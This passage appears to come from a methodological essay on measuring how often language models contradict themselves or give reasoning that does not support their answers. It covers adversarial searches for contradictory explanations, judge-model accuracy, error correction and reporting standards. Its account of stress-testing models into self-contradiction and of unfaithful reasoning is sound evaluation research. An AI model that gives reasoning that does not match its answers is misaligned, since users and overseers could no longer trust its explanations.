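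The 18.4% covers only responses with right reasoning and a wrong answer. Adding the 2.5% with wrong reasoning and a right answer gives 20.9%, and the responses that got both wrong may include more mismatches.

Yeh and colleagues treat lower overlap scores, such as a 4% drop in BLEU-2, as a loss of consistency. Some of these scores cover only explanations for correct answers. Because each attack makes different answers wrong, those scores cover a different set of explanations for each attack.

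### Existence and frequency

A search can prove that a model is able to contradict itself. One clear pair is enough, however strange the route to it. But a search's success rate depends on how hard it tries. The 2023 attack tried about nine statements per input on e-SNLI, and 1.70% of them hit. If each attempt had an independent 1.70% chance, the share of inputs with at least one hit would be

1 − (1 − 0.017)⁹ = 14.3%

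This is close to the reported 12.88%. With 50 attempts per input, the rate for the same model would be about 58%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the 58% is only an illustration.

Estimating how often contradictions occur in ordinary use requires a random sample of ordinary inputs. A random sample from a benchmark gives the rate for that benchmark, which may be quite different. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. Ye and Durrett found three mismatches in 250 responses, a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 3.5%.

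Finding no label–explanation mismatches in 50 random responses is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. This upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of responses.

Camburu and colleagues also read 50 explanations and found no inconsistent pairs, but a limit on the rate of such pairs needs a different calculation. Fifty explanations form 1,225 pairs, and 3 ÷ 1,225 would give a limit of 0.24%. This is far too low because each explanation belongs to 49 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

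Suppose that 5% of a model's explanations about snowboarding say it is done indoors and the rest say it is done outdoors. Then 9.5% of all pairs conflict. But a random sample of 50 explanations will include no indoor ones 7.7% of the time, and a reader will then find no conflict in any of the 1,225 pairs. It is safer to put each explanation in only one pair, which leaves 25 pairs and an upper limit of about 11%. For the 20 explanations about women that the researchers read, this method gives ten pairs and an upper limit of about 26%.

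A low rate among pairs can also mean many contradictions. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 660,000 pairs of explanations containing "woman" were contradictory, there would be about 66 contradictory pairs, but a random sample of 20 explanations would almost certainly include none of them.

### Rules, classifiers and judge models

The rules and exact matching in both searches miss paraphrases and let some false contradictions through. But anyone who reruns the program on the same explanations gets the same verdicts and can trace each one to a rule.

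NLI classifiers and judge models can recognise paraphrases. A classifier can take one explanation as the premise and the other as the hypothesis, while a judge model receives both in a prompt with instructions. No published study seems to have tested either on a large set of inconsistent pairs that people have checked, but measurements exist for related tasks.

Cao and colleagues tested their classifier, which checks whether reasoning supports an answer, on about 18,000 responses. The last column below shows a calculation of how many of its flags would be correct if 10% of responses were inconsistent.

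| Task | Inconsistent responses caught | Consistent responses passed | Real share of flags at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.7% | 86.1% | 38% |
| Spatial questions | 87.4% | 91.1% | 52% |
| Puzzles | 97.5% | 97.1% | 79% |

Judging from the published figures, about half of the test responses were inconsistent, so the classifier's flags were correct more often in the test than they would be on ordinary output. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the test measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

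Long reasoning seems unlikely to explain the poor results on mathematics, because Cao and colleagues capped those responses at 512 tokens and the others at 1,024. The conclusion of a mathematical response may just be harder to identify, especially if the response tries several values or stops before the end.

Judge models agree with people very well on simple questions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared their judge with a human reader on whether 300 responses answered yes or no, and Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.994. But kappa was only 0.38 for whether the model had changed its facts between two reversed questions, 0.50 for whether its answer had failed to follow its reasoning, and 0.21 for whether it had switched arguments. These last three judgements are much closer to those needed to recognise an inconsistent pair.

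The researchers also combined changed facts, switched arguments and a category for other patterns into one label. The judge gave this label to 98.4% of the pairs that people had given it, and people agreed with 88.4% of the judge's labels. The researchers call the judge very reliable for this purpose, but kappa was only 0.34. Together, these three figures imply that people applied the label to about 193 of the 227 pairs, and that the judge also applied it to about 25 of the other 34. A judge that applied it to every pair would have done almost as well.

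Negation is one source of error because a model's "no" can mean that the comparison is false, that the model can't verify it, or that the two values are equal. If the values are equal, "no" is the correct answer to both the question and its reverse. The instructions for Arcuschin and colleagues' judge distinguish these meanings, but a simple search for "no" would not.

General statements also lead to disagreement about the right verdict, because careful people can read a sentence like "A man is a prisoner" differently.

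Missing context can cause a detector to report false contradictions and miss real ones. A classifier trained on SNLI learns to treat two sentences as descriptions of one scene, so it would probably label "a man is sitting" and "a man is standing" a contradiction even if the photograph shows two men. It would also miss the film recommender's contradiction if it received only the two identical reasons. Giving the detector the context part and both labels should help in these cases.

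Small changes to a judge's instructions can also affect the rate. Cao and colleagues used one set of instructions for responses collected during training and another for the final benchmarks. If the reasoning and the answer to a puzzle agree on a value that isn't among the options, a judge following the training instructions marks the response as consistent. Under the benchmark instructions, the judge marks the reasoning as having no conclusion, which the researchers treat as inconsistent. The benchmark instructions also omit the correct answer, which an earlier version included, so that the judge can't read it into vague reasoning.

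### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading rate when contradictions are rare. Suppose 2% of responses contain one, and a judge catches 95% of these but also flags 3% of the responses that are fine. For 10,000 responses, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No contradiction | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
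| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 4.84%, more than twice the true rate, and only 190 of the 484 flags (39%) are correct. Similarly, the model that Arcuschin and colleagues used to filter out ambiguous questions flagged 118 of 400 questions in a check, and a human reader agreed with only 45 of those flags (38%). Such false flags do little harm in a filter, since they only discard some good questions, but they would inflate a measured rate.

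If we know how often the judge errs, we can recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share caught − false-alarm rate)

With an estimated false-alarm rate of 3%, the calculated true rate is (4.84 − 3) ÷ (95 − 3) = 2%. This result depends heavily on the false-alarm estimate. With the same measured rate, an estimate of 2% would give a true rate of 3.1%, and an estimate of 4% would give 0.9%.

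It is often easier to hand-check random samples of the flagged and passed responses separately:

true rate = (share flagged × real share of flags) + (share passed × contradictions among passed)

Suppose people read 200 flagged responses and find that 79 contain real contradictions, then read 500 passed responses and find none. The flagged responses contribute 4.84% × 39.5%, or 1.9%, to the true rate. The passed responses contribute nothing in the sample, but finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, which could add almost 0.6 points. The true rate is therefore probably between about 1.9% and 2.5%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the flagged responses' contribution. Reading only the flagged responses would miss any contradictions among the passed ones.

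Checking an automated judge against people requires comparing their verdicts on individual responses, because two raters can report the same total and disagree about which responses are faulty. Huang and colleagues report only totals. In all six of their comparisons, people found fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini did, averaging 14.3% to its 16.9%. GPT-4o-mini could have raised a few false alarms, but the gap could also be chance, because people read only 50 responses for each comparison.

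### One response or many

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Ye and Durrett avoided this by always taking the most probable next word, so each input has one fixed response. This makes the result easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show how close the decision was, since a label with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with 99%. The worked examples in the prompt also affect results. Their consistency figures come from a single set of examples, and when they varied the examples, the accuracy of the strongest model they tested had a standard deviation of 7.6 points on e-SNLI when it gave its explanation before its label.

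Repeated responses help separate guessing from a systematic pattern. Suppose a model knows nothing about two films and answers yes half the time, whichever film the question names first. With one response to each version of the question, it will contradict itself on half of the pairs. With ten responses to each, it will give the same answer at least 15 times out of 20 on only about 4% of pairs.

In a separate test, Arcuschin and colleagues varied the randomness of GPT-4o-mini's outputs. The rate was 13.1% at a low setting, 13.7% at their usual setting and 12.7% at a high one. We would expect such similar rates if most of the flagged pairs reflected a stable tendency.

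When the researchers rechecked the flagged pairs with more responses, 76% still qualified on average across eight models. This average gives a model with two flagged pairs as much weight as one with about 89. Counting every pair equally gives about 70%. Some losses are expected, since pairs that barely qualified by luck tend to drop out. But the true rates aren't necessarily 30% lower, because the researchers rechecked only flagged pairs, and some of the others might have qualified with more responses.

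The sample is also less varied than its 4,834 question pairs might suggest, because each pair of films or places appears in two of them, such as one with "larger" and one with "smaller". The confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini, 12.57% to 14.47%, treats the question pairs as independent, so it is probably somewhat too narrow.

### What to report with a rate

To judge an inconsistency rate, a reader needs to know:

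- What counts as a case. Contradictions, unclear explanations and reasoning without a conclusion should have separate counts.
- Where the inputs came from and, for a search, how many attempts it made per input.
- The numerator and denominator as plain numbers, and what happened to refusals and unfinished responses.
- The model version, the prompt, the randomness setting and the number of responses per input.
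- The detector's full instructions, the share of real cases it catches and its false-alarm rate. People should check these on the same kind of text, with at least two readers and a figure for how often they agree.
- A confidence interval that allows for related inputs.
- The flagged cases themselves, so that others can reread them.

When Arcuschin and colleagues compared two judge models, they listed a rate of 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini, under the same name as the 13.49% in their main results. Both judges gave 32.3%, so the choice of judge can't explain the difference, and they don't give another explanation in the comparison.
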